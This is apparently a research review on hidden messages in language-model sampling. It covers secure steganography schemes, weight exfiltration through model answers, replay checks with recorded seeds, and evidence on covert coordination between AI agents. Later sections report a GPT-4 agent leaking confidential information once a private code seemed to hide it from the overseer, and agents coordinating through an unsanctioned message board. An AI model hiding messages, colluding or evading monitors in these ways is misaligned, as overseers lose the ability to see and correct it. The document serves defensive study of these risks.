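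D(C ‖ S) = Σ C(x)·log₂(C(x)/S(x))

The sum covers every possible text x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case an observer can do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

Small changes to word probabilities become easier to detect as a text gets longer. Suppose a hidden-message scheme works only with probabilities such as 1/2 and 1/4, so it changes the probability of "overcast" from 0.3 to 0.25 and of "dull" from 0.2 to 0.25. No reader would notice, and the relative entropy is only 0.0145 bits per token. But if every token had this flaw, each additional 69 tokens of a long text would roughly halve the chance that the best statistical test misses it, at a fixed false-positive rate. The example is realistic, since *Discop* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.008 to 0.013 bits per token for an earlier method that sorts words into groups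 of nearly equal probability.

Computational undetectability is a weaker standard, under which a difference may exist but no practical algorithm can find it. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines a scheme as secure if an observer who can collect ordinary samples and choose the hidden messages still does almost no better than guessing. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's definition of an undetectable watermark follows the same idea. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography schemes exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes that such functions exist.

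Their proof also needed a perfect source of ordinary samples. They warned that a person might not be able to provide one, since someone who has just written a sentence can't write an independent alternative. A language model can be such a source, because software can return it to the same point in a text and draw again. The model also outputs the probability of every token, which made much more efficient schemes possible.

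Both definitions depend on what counts as ordinary. Cachin notes that encrypted data is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Likewise, model output might look suspicious in a handwritten letter, but an observer expects to see it on a chatbot service.

### What Meteor, minimum-entropy coupling and Discop established

Kaptchuk and colleagues designed Meteor for people whose governments block encrypted messages. Earlier schemes with security proofs could fail when the next word was nearly certain, because they assumed some uncertainty at every step. One such scheme failed every time the researchers tried to hide 16 bytes in text from GPT-2. After they adapted it to collect entropy over several tokens, it worked but needed 2.3 to 13.6 kilobytes of text.

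Meteor varies the amount of hidden data with the entropy of each step, so a predictable word carries little or nothing. The researchers proved that no practical observer can distinguish its text from the model's ordinary output, but they did not claim that the text would pass as human writing.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes every perfectly secure scheme mathematically. A scheme's probabilities can be set out in a table with a row for each possible encrypted message, a column for each possible text, and the probability of each combination in the cells. The table is a coupling if each row adds up to the probability of its encrypted message and each column adds up to the model's probability for its text. A scheme is perfectly secure if and only if its table is a coupling. The fixed totals preserve the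 model's distribution, as they do in textGrain's table.

Many tables have the right totals, but they don't all convey the same amount of information:

information = H(messages) + H(texts) − H(table)

H stands for entropy. The totals fix the first two terms, so the most efficient scheme uses the table with the lowest entropy, called a minimum-entropy coupling. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large tables, but fast methods come within one bit of it. In tests on text, speech and images, the resulting scheme's output differed from ordinary output by no more than rounding error.

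The drawback is speed, because at the most efficient setting the calculation took roughly ten times as long as running the model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) concludes that the method is hard to use with a full vocabulary and also criticises its bit errors. The errors seem less serious than the slowness, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured errors in fewer than one in a million bits at the setting they used.

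Discop showed that a scheme can preserve the distribution, run quickly and use nearly all the available entropy. On GPT-2, it used 92% to 95% of the entropy, or 3.5 to 5.8 bits per token. It made generation 14% to 21% slower with top-p filtering and about twice as slow without it. GPT-2 had 3.8 to 6.1 bits of entropy per token in these tests, so a model with less entropy could carry fewer hidden bits per token. The security proof by Ding and colleagues assumes that the random numbers shared by the sender and receiver are truly random, so in practice the guarantee is no stronger than the generator that produces them.

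### How much a text can carry

A hidden message can't contain more information than the choices that produced the text. *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, a 2008 information theory paper, proves a general version of this limit for a sender who alters an existing work, assuming nobody else changes it afterward. The capacity is the entropy that remains in the altered version once the original is known. A language model has no original to alter, so the limit is the total entropy of its draws.

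| Channel | Most it can carry, on average | Equivalent at 8 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| The draws of a 500-token answer with 1 bit of entropy per token | 500 bits | 62 characters |
| The draws of a 500-token answer with 0.1 bits per token | 50 bits | 6 characters |
| A 32-bit seed, whatever the length of the answer | 32 bits | 4 characters |
| A basic watermark | One yes-or-no answer | None |

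A watermark carries little information because it has to survive editing. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient watermark messages carry about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy. Steganography can use nearly all the entropy because it only has to work when nobody changes the text.

A seed can carry a message without any change to the sampling software. The sender picks a seed that encodes the message, and the receiver recovers it from the text by trying every possible seed, as in the experiments described earlier. The message must therefore be short enough for the receiver to complete this search. Mächtle and colleagues note that a 32-bit message can still be useful, for example to select one of several prearranged actions or point to an item in a public dataset.

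Rinberg and colleagues are concerned that an intruder could steal a model's parameters by hiding small pieces of them in many answers. At 500 bits per answer, a one-terabyte model would take 16 billion answers. A service would need about 44 years to send that many at a million answers a day, or 16 days at a billion a day.

The entropy limit can also help check published claims. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could carry 225 kilobytes, but they probably meant kilobits. The audio had 24,000 samples per second with an average of 0.35 bits of entropy each, which limits the message to about 252 kilobits, or 32 kilobytes.

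### What a hidden channel needs

The efficient schemes depend on four conditions:

- The sender controls the sampler or its random numbers. This could be the provider, an intruder on the inference server or someone who runs an open-weight model. A user who can set only the seed is limited to the much smaller seed channel.
- The sender and receiver share a secret key. Without one, anyone with the same model could read the data.
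- The receiver can reproduce the token probabilities, which normally takes the same model, prompt and settings.
- The text arrives exactly as the sampler produced it.

Some schemes relax these conditions but carry less data. Public-key methods, such as the adapted scheme that needed kilobytes of text to hide 16 bytes, don't require the sender and receiver to agree on a secret in advance. In one of Hopper and colleagues' designs, the receiver needs only the key, so keeping the model private isn't complete protection. That design hides at most one bit in each passage, and the passage must have enough entropy.

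A provider can best prevent hidden messages by restricting who controls the sampler, using the same limits on seeds and code changes that protect the random number generator. It can do little to stop two outsiders from sharing a key.

### How edits and token boundaries disrupt delivery

The receiver needs the original tokens, but the text doesn't show their boundaries. If the receiver's software splits the text differently, it calculates the later probabilities from a different sequence and may assign hidden bits to the wrong draws. *TI-StegoAlign* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,979 transmissions. When the token boundaries differed, the first wrong bit led to at least three more in 45.3% of cases. Researchers have developed several ways to prevent these errors, so a provider can't rely on them as a defence against hidden messages.

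Paraphrasing does more damage because it replaces the words that carried the data. Changing even one word can alter the probabilities of everything after it. According to Hopper and colleagues, postal censors in the Second World War used a similar defence, sometimes deleting innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a hidden message. The same researchers proved that a scheme can survive limited tampering, but Meteor, minimum-entropy coupling and Discop were all designed on the assumption that there is none.

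To disrupt hidden messages, a provider could have a second model reword every answer before sending it to the user. That model would have to run on a separate, trusted server, because an intruder who controlled its draws could put a new message into the reworded text. Rewording would also erase most watermarks, so the second model would need to add the watermark again. Rewording is poorly suited to program code, quotations and medical doses, where small changes can do harm. It may also preserve a message that depends on which facts the answer mentions rather than on its exact wording.

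### Why reading the text is not enough

Simple filters can catch careless attempts to hide a message. Rinberg and colleagues describe filters that look for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, and filters that flag text with unusually high perplexity. An intruder who forces unlikely words into an answer risks being caught by the perplexity filters. An ideal hidden message doesn't add to this risk, because each word appears exactly as often as the model would normally choose it.

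This defeats every possible test that uses only the text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain perfectly hidden messages, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. Answers with hidden messages have the same distribution, so the detector must flag 1% of them too. On average, it will flag 99 ordinary answers and one with a hidden message. A flagged answer is therefore no more likely to contain a message than one picked at random. A more sensitive detector or a larger collection of texts wouldn't help.

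In practice, software that hides messages may not preserve the model's distribution exactly. Ding and colleagues tested published code for Meteor and found that, with a top-p of 0.8, it departed from the model's distribution by about 0.05 bits per token on average and by more than 8 bits at the worst step. They attribute this to the way the code cuts off and rounds probabilities, not to Meteor's design. An overseer who has the model and the prompts could look for such errors, but finding none would not rule out a hidden message, because a well-made one has no detectable flaw.

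A provider that watermarks its output can also check for hidden messages by running its watermark detector on its own answers. If an intruder replaces the keyed random numbers with encrypted data, the watermark disappears, so the provider may notice that the detector finds fewer marks than usual. This check covers only the part of the draw that the watermark key determines.

To find a perfectly hidden message, the overseer needs evidence about where the random numbers came from. The most direct evidence is a trusted record of the seed, which makes the draw repeatable and leaves very few tokens the sampler could legitimately have chosen.

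## Checking outputs by repeating the draw with the recorded seed

If a provider records the seed of every response, it can later repeat the draw on a trusted machine and see whether the same tokens come out. This replay check can expose a message hidden in ordinary-looking text, because it compares the response with the one text the seed should have produced.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a replay check to guard against an intruder who controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's parameters in the model's answers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to test whether a company runs the model it advertises.

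### From the log to the investigation

The check has five steps:

1. A gateway between the users and the inference server records each prompt and response, along with the seed, the sampling settings and the versions of the model and code.
2. A random process that the inference server can't predict selects some of the responses.
3. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on them with the recorded seeds.
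4. That server compares the token it selects at each position with the one in the response.
5. Staff investigate any response, account or machine with too many mismatches.

The trusted server runs the model once over the whole recorded text to get the probabilities at every position, then repeats each draw separately. It doesn't regenerate the response, because a single different token would change the context for every later one. If the response has "dull" where the seed selects "overcast", the server records a mismatch and keeps "dull" as the context for the next token. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this kind of processing has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating text.

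The number of responses to check depends on the share that an intruder has altered, not on the total traffic. If the share is 1%, a sample of 460 responses has a 99% chance of containing at least one altered response, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of containing at least 100. Random checks therefore work well against the theft of a large file, which takes many responses, but not against the theft of a short secret. If an intruder hides a password in one response out of a million, a sample of 12,460 has about a 1% chance of including it.

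### Why a known seed leaves little room for a message

In the earlier example, a sender could use the choice between "grey", "overcast" and "dull" to convey up to 1.49 bits on average. The trusted server can compute the random number from the seed. If that number is 0.62, an honest sampler using the inverse transform picks "overcast", so "grey" is a mismatch even though it is the most likely word. An intruder's text would have to match the random numbers at every step, which removes nearly all the choices that could carry a message.

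The share of matching tokens can be high even when something is wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed responses with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of the tokens still matched. This happened because most positions had only one likely token, so the useful evidence comes from positions with more than one.

### Why honest runs still differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually use less precise numbers and add thousands of them at a time.

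The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch (the requests that the server processes together). The batch changes with traffic, so even one machine can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their subnetworks, can vary more, because a tiny difference may send a token to a different subnetwork.

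These differences rarely change the chosen token. The number 0.62 is far from the boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, so a small shift in the probabilities has no effect. But if the number is 0.5001 and rounding raises the probability of "grey" from 0.5 to 0.5002, "grey" replaces "overcast".

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often tokens matched in tests of about 400,000 to 800,000 tokens each. The trusted server used an H200 GPU and vLLM in every test.

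| How the response was generated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Older GPU type (A100) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Model compressed to 4-bit numbers | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of over 98% therefore holds for most honest set-ups, but not all. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had the match rate that depended most on hardware and software.

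Even with a fixed seed, outputs vary more on hosted services than on a controlled machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and grouped the responses by their shared openings. About 95% of the openings had only one continuation, compared with 99.8% in a similar test of Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own machine.

### Scoring tokens and setting the threshold

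A replay check has to tolerate rounding differences without accepting every mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate each token's fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest run with the recorded seed would pick that token, given the usual numerical noise. The check flags any token whose likelihood is below a threshold.

For the inverse transform, the check models the noise as a bell curve centred on the recorded random number. A token's likelihood is the share of the curve that falls within its stretch of the line. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01, which is larger than typical rounding noise but keeps the arithmetic simple. If the number is 0.62, "overcast" has a likelihood of almost 100%. If the number is 0.505, just above the boundary between "grey" and "overcast" at 0.5, "overcast" has 69% and "grey" has 31%.

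With a threshold of 10%, the check accepts either word in the second case, so an intruder could send one bit by choosing between them. With a threshold of 40%, it accepts only "overcast", but wrongly flags the 31% of honest runs that produce "grey". The table gives the averages over all possible random numbers in this example.

| Likelihood threshold | Honest tokens flagged | Most a sender could convey per token |
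|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.05 bits |
| 1% | 0.014% | 0.09 bits |

Even the loosest of these thresholds leaves only about a sixteenth of the original 1.49 bits.

The exponential rule needs a different calculation. Karvonen and colleagues' score, Token-DiFR, adds the recorded Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit, then measures how far the response's token falls below the highest total. In the earlier example, the totals were −0.173 for "overcast", −0.606 for "grey" and −1.795 for "dull", so "overcast" scores 0, "grey" 0.43 and "dull" 1.62. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, about 99.9% of tokens scored 0.15 or less, so even "grey" would stand out. Rinberg and colleagues turn these gaps into likelihoods by simulating small errors in the logits.

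### How much of a model could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder can rewrite every outgoing message and has a partner outside who knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities. They tested four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 500 tokens per answer.

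The researchers counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position, rather than testing particular attacks. If it accepts two, the intruder can send at most one bit there, whatever the method. Adding up these maximums over all positions gives an upper limit on what can leak without detection.

The likelihood estimate gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the researchers also looked at each token's rank among the model's logits. They class a token that fails the likelihood test as suspicious if it ranks in the top eight and as dangerous if it doesn't. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, because it is one of eight, while a dangerous one can carry about 17, because it could be any token in the vocabulary.

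On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in its abstract and 10⁻²% in its introduction. The results text describes the rate only as minimal, but an accompanying plot labels it in per cent, so the rate is most likely 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) read it the same way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

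At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. At 1% per token, more than 99% would. The rate counts only tokens classed as dangerous, and up to 0.5% of honest tokens may be classed as suspicious.

Even at the lower rate, a service that checks a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 alarms, far too many for staff to investigate one by one. Rinberg and colleagues recommend adding up the scores by response, account or machine, but they don't give a single formula, because a defender can't know how an intruder will spread the message. They suggest limiting the output of a suspicious account or isolating a suspicious machine while staff investigate. To protect privacy, a provider can count alarms under temporary pseudonyms and look at the account only if the total is high.

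### What a 200-fold slowdown means

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day. If an intruder could use all of that traffic to smuggle out the model, the theft would take about a day. If only 0.5% is usable, the intruder gets 5 gigabytes a day and needs 200 days. By then, the provider may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

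This comparison overstates the check's benefit, because it assumes an intruder who can send any token at any time. A simple perplexity filter would catch the resulting gibberish, so a careful intruder is already limited to the entropy of normal text. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements imply that Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 0.39 bits of entropy per token at the same settings, though on different prompts. The replay check leaves at most 0.5% of 17 bits, or 0.085 bits per token. The guaranteed slowdown for a careful intruder on ordinary prompts is therefore closer to 5 times than to 200.

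The advantage should be larger if the intruder's partner asks for something unpredictable, such as a list of random numbers. Those responses have much more entropy, but the recorded seed still accounts for nearly all of it. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a partner might also find prompts that lead to unusually many near-ties, where the check has to accept more than one token. They do not determine how much this would raise the limit.

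The time a theft takes also depends on the size of the service. Cankaya and colleagues round the remaining leak to 0.1 bits per token and consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At full capacity, with the intruder controlling every response, the cluster could leak 40 megabits a second. A thief could also save time by compressing the model. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that this could shrink it up to 16 times with little loss, because stolen parameters don't have to be in a form that runs efficiently.

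| Case | Leak per day | Time to steal a 1 TB model | Time if compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of text a day, no check | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 1 TB of text a day, with the check | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, with the check | 432 GB | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |

Keeping the seed from the intruder's partner would lower the limit, because the partner couldn't tell which positions offered a choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions do, usually between two options, and prove a limit of about 0.02 bits per token for these values. The proof assumes a seed longer than the response, random numbers that depend on the tokens already chosen, and a cap on how many alternatives the server can try. They give another formula for a stricter system, which releases each random number only after the server has committed to the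 previous token. With the same values, the formula as printed gives 0.86 bits. It probably contains an error, since a stricter system shouldn't have a higher limit.

### Testing which model a company runs

Replay checks are also useful to providers who don't expect an intruder. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that often kept the most likely token from being selected and went unnoticed for weeks. A company might also save money by secretly running a compressed model.

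Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 tokens to do so at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It detected a wrong seed within a few hundred tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the comparison set included honest runs on several GPU set-ups, the standard score couldn't detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 within the 1% false-positive limit, even with 10,000 tokens. It could detect the increase when both sides used the same hardware and software.

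An average can also hide rare faults. In one test, the sampler chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time, instead of using the model's probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this fault wasn't detectable from the average score, but it was detectable with 10,000 tokens when only the most extreme scores were counted. A message hidden in a few tokens would probably look similar, so a provider should monitor both kinds of score.

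Outsiders can use the method only if they have the model's parameters, which rules out most leading commercial models. They also need the seed, unless the temperature is zero, because the sampler should then always choose the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero. Groq's and SiliconFlow's results were consistent with the versions they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which could explain much of the gap. A dishonest company could pass this test by running the full model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero.

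Some earlier methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit model. But fingerprints can't reveal a hidden message, because an intruder can write any text and then run the correct model on it to get valid fingerprints.

### What the provider has to trust

The intruder must not be able to change the log, predict which responses the provider will check, or control the server that checks them. The gateway should log the text that leaves, since a compromised inference server could report a harmless response and send a different one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using cryptographic hashes to reveal later changes to the log. The checking server can run simpler and slower software than the inference server and needs to send out little more than its results, so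 it is easier to isolate.

The inference server also must not choose the seed. Mächtle and colleagues showed that the choice of seed can carry a message, and a replay would not detect it because every token would match. Restarting causes the same problem, because a server that can try 1,024 seeds and choose which response to return can convey up to 10 bits per response. The gateway should therefore generate the seed, tie it to the request, and record and limit any retries. If users may supply seeds, the gateway should mix them with a secret key, as recommended earlier.

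Replay checks examine only the tokens, so they would miss information that an intruder sent through the timing of the response or by making some requests fail. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the number of network packets sent in each hundredth of a second could convey up to 19 bits, and the order of packets potentially much more. Their proposed gateway device would send packets in a fixed order and on a fixed schedule. Faked failures are a much smaller risk because, at a normal failure rate, they could convey only about 1,000 bits a day from the 200,000-GPU cluster.

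Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding. The trusted server would need both models and information on whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model. A provider that uses speculative decoding can't assume that the 0.5% limit applies to its service.

### Removing the rounding differences

If honest runs always matched exactly, the provider could treat every mismatch as an error, and the intruder would have no tolerance to exploit. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that gives the same results regardless of the batch. Cankaya and colleagues describe the slowdown as supposedly minimal. Using such software and the same type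 of GPU for generating and checking would probably help a provider more than refining the score. The provider would still need the log, the trusted server and seeds that the inference server can't choose.

Later work applies replay checks to international agreements on AI, where the company and the inspector don't trust each other. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that an inspector record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic and ask the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. Cankaya and colleagues' device would record similar fingerprints and combine random numbers from both sides, each fixed before either is revealed, so that neither side controls the result. Cankaya and colleagues use these numbers for network data, but the same method could supply sampling seeds. Neither design has a working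 prototype yet, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' code already works with unmodified vLLM.

### Adding the watermark key to the record

A watermark changes the draw, so a replay without the watermark key would produce many false mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues say their check works with watermarking if the trusted server has the key. They don't give details, so the following advice is an inference from how the watermarks work.

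The log should contain the key's version number, not the key itself, because more people and programs can read the log than the key. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens determine every random number, so the trusted server needs no separate seed. SynthID-Text, textGrain and AutoMark also use fresh random numbers, so the log must include the seed for those numbers. If the sampler treats repeated windows differently from new ones, the trusted server must do the same.

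Someone could then also steal the key from the trusted server, so the server should receive only the working keys for the responses it is checking.

A replay is much stricter than a watermark detector, which tolerates some edits. Rinberg and colleagues describe the replay as an extremely brittle watermark, one that fails as soon as the text differs from what the model should have produced.

### Messages that replay cannot detect

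A replay shows whether the server ran the recorded model as claimed, but not whether the model's answer is harmless. Suppose a model has learned to begin a weather report with "grey" to signal one thing and "overcast" to signal another. It raises the probability of the word that carries the signal, and the sampler draws from those probabilities as usual. The trusted server has the same model, prompt and seed, so it gets the same word and reports a match.

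If an intruder installed the altered model only on the inference server, the trusted copy would give different probabilities, which could expose the change. But if the approved model already behaves this way, both copies will give the same probabilities. Detecting such a message requires evidence about why the model gives one word a higher probability than another, which the record of the draw doesn't contain.

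## Judging whether models could coordinate through sampling

The evidence on whether models could send each other hidden messages is newer and weaker than the evidence on whether a person can hide one in a model's answers.

### Who controls the random numbers

Discussions of secret messages between AI systems often merge three claims. The first is that a compromised sampler can hide a message in a model's answers. The second is that a model with tools can run its own sampler. The third is that a model can signal another model through its wording, even when the provider draws every token honestly.

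| Claim | Who controls the random numbers | What carries the message | Where a provider could find evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised sampler | Whoever controls the inference server | The draw | A replay with the recorded seed |
| Agent with its own sampler | The agent, inside its own program | The draw in that program | Records of the agent's code and tool use |
| Signalling through wording | The provider | The model's probabilities | Changes in wording when the model's information changes |

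The model isn't coordinating with anyone when a person uses a compromised sampler to send a message. It computes its usual probabilities, and the person controls how the sampler draws tokens from them.

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs. The provider draws the agent's own tokens, but the agent could run a program that generates text with a second model, then send that text to a receiver. A replay of the agent's tokens would match, because the agent only copied the program's output. If the receiver is also a model, this is coordination through sampling in the strict sense, since both sender and receiver are models and one of them controls the random numbers that carry the message.

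Signalling through wording is also coordination between models, but the message travels in the probabilities, and the draw gets in the way.

### Why an honest draw gets in the way

Suppose two models share a code in which "grey" means yes and "overcast" means no, and each word normally has a probability of 0.5. A model that wants to signal "no" can't pick "overcast" itself. It can only make the word more likely and leave the rest to the draw. If the draw picks the wrong word with probability e, and yes and no are equally likely, one word can carry at most this many bits:

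1 + e·log₂(e) + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

| Probability of the intended word | Wrong signals | Most one word can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.92 bits |

At a probability of 0.7, the model needs more than eight such words for each bit. At 0.99 it needs just over one, but its distribution changes drastically. An overseer who ran the model on the same input would see a probability of 0.99 where 0.5 is normal, and nearly every new draw would give the same word.

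The change is harder to see in finished texts. If the model signals yes and no equally often, "grey" and "overcast" each still appear half the time. In the original example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same code would raise the frequency of "overcast" from 30% to about 50%, and "dull" would almost disappear. To keep all three frequencies unchanged, the model would need accurate estimates of its own probabilities and would have to balance them across messages.

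Current models have trouble producing even a distribution that someone asks for (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 10 of 11 models failed on all 15 distributions tested.

The random draw sometimes has less influence on a model's answer than the temperature would suggest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when researchers asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B for an occupation 200 times at a temperature of 1, its answers had only about 1.1 bits of entropy. Varying the wording of the question raised this to about 2.8 bits. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a possible explanation. After a prompt such as "Think of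 a food", a model's choice of food may be fixed before it produces its first token, so the draw has little influence on the topic.

A model could therefore choose a topic more reliably than a particular word. But the choice carries a message only if it depends on what the sender wants to convey, because the receiver learns nothing from an answer that would have appeared anyway.

A model can also adapt as it writes, because it receives each drawn token as input. If sampling produces an unhelpful word, the model can adjust the rest of the sentence. The noise therefore makes signalling less efficient but not impossible.

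### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes what two models would need to communicate secretly. The models must agree on which features of the text carry the message and how to encode and decode it. The most secure methods also require a shared key and matching settings.

The researchers then tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills involved. GPT-4, the strongest of them, had uneven results.

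| Test of GPT-4 | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a copy of itself on a random whole number | 50% |
| Agreeing with a copy on a simple encoding scheme | 56% |
| Agreeing with a copy on a scheme written as program code | 22% |
| Agreeing with a copy on a complex scheme | 16% |
| Encoding and decoding text in Base64, a standard format | 92% |
| Encoding and decoding with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter | 54% |
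| Coordinating through altered text without an overseer noticing | 26% |

GPT-4 could perform modern encryption only with a tool that runs code. It could only occasionally state its own token probabilities for whole sentences, and only in toy settings. Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time couldn't use advanced methods of hiding messages, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. They also noted that GPT-4 had improved greatly on earlier models.

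There is a proof that a neural network could in principle compute its own pseudorandom numbers from its input, without any outside source of randomness. A model that did this could choose a word internally and then give it nearly all the probability, so the provider's random draw would hardly affect the output. The proof shows that a large enough network could contain such a calculation, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

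### Why a model might try

The ability to coordinate matters less if models have no reason to use it. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent whose score is the sum of two parts, one for achieving its main goal and one for following the rules. Suppose honest agents score 10, colluding adds 5, and getting caught by a monitor subtracts 8. Collusion then scores 7 if the monitor catches it and 15 if it doesn't. Training that rewards the score would favour secret collusion, even if nobody designed the agents to deceive.

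The paper also ranks honest behaviour above open collusion, but this holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain. The calculation assumes that secret collusion never fails. If the monitor catches it with probability r, the expected score is 15 − 8r. This is better than honesty only when r is below 62.5%, so monitoring can remove the incentive to collude secretly without catching every attempt.

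In one experiment, a GPT-4 agent was given confidential investment information and told not to reveal it. It refused until a user supplied a basis for a private code that the overseer seemed not to know, and then it shared the information. This shows that its refusal depended partly on whether it expected an overseer to notice. But the user proposed the secrecy and supplied the basis for the code, so the result doesn't show that models would start such an exchange on their own.

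*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a tendency to coordinate. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Because they could post messages there, the agents didn't need to hide anything in the random draws used in sampling. An operator should therefore close off shared files, caches and other ordinary channels before worrying about subtle patterns in wording.

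### What newer tests measured

*Early signs of steganographic capabilities in frontier LLMs* (2025), an influential early test of newer models by Zolkowski and colleagues, counted a transmission as a failure if the decoder couldn't reconstruct the original message. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues point out that this criterion doesn't show whether the sender failed to encode the message or the receiver failed to read it.

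Tailor and colleagues therefore measured the two steps separately. They generated 7,200 texts with Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, using six encoding rules. The sender received an ordinary task, a message to hide and the encoding rule. The receiver, a fresh run of the same model, got the text, the task and the rule.

Two of the rules specified where the message's letters had to appear. The recovery rates below are calculated from the paper's counts, with 400 texts for each model and rule.

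| Model | Messages recovered, easier rule | Messages recovered, harder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 99% | 95% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61% | 9% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored only 9% on the harder rule, mainly because 337 of its 400 texts were too short to follow it. A better instruction about length might have raised the score considerably, so 9% isn't a reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

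The receivers also differed sharply in how well they recovered messages. Given the same 158 texts with messages in a less obvious form, Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude 1. In a separate set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the message raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30. Explaining the scheme can therefore remove much of a model's apparent inability to receive messages.

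Recovery rates can also overstate how well a receiver reads hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed by one letter. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in only four. It probably recognised most of the word and corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so its answers did depend on the text. But correcting letters by guesswork would make Gemini unreliable for a random key, in which every character matters.

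In 706 texts, 675 of them from Gemini, the researchers found messages in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. As a check, they used the same procedures to search 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. An overseer who looks only for the expected encoding could miss these messages. But the models had been told to hide a message, so the result shows that they carried out a request flexibly, not that they decided to communicate on their own.

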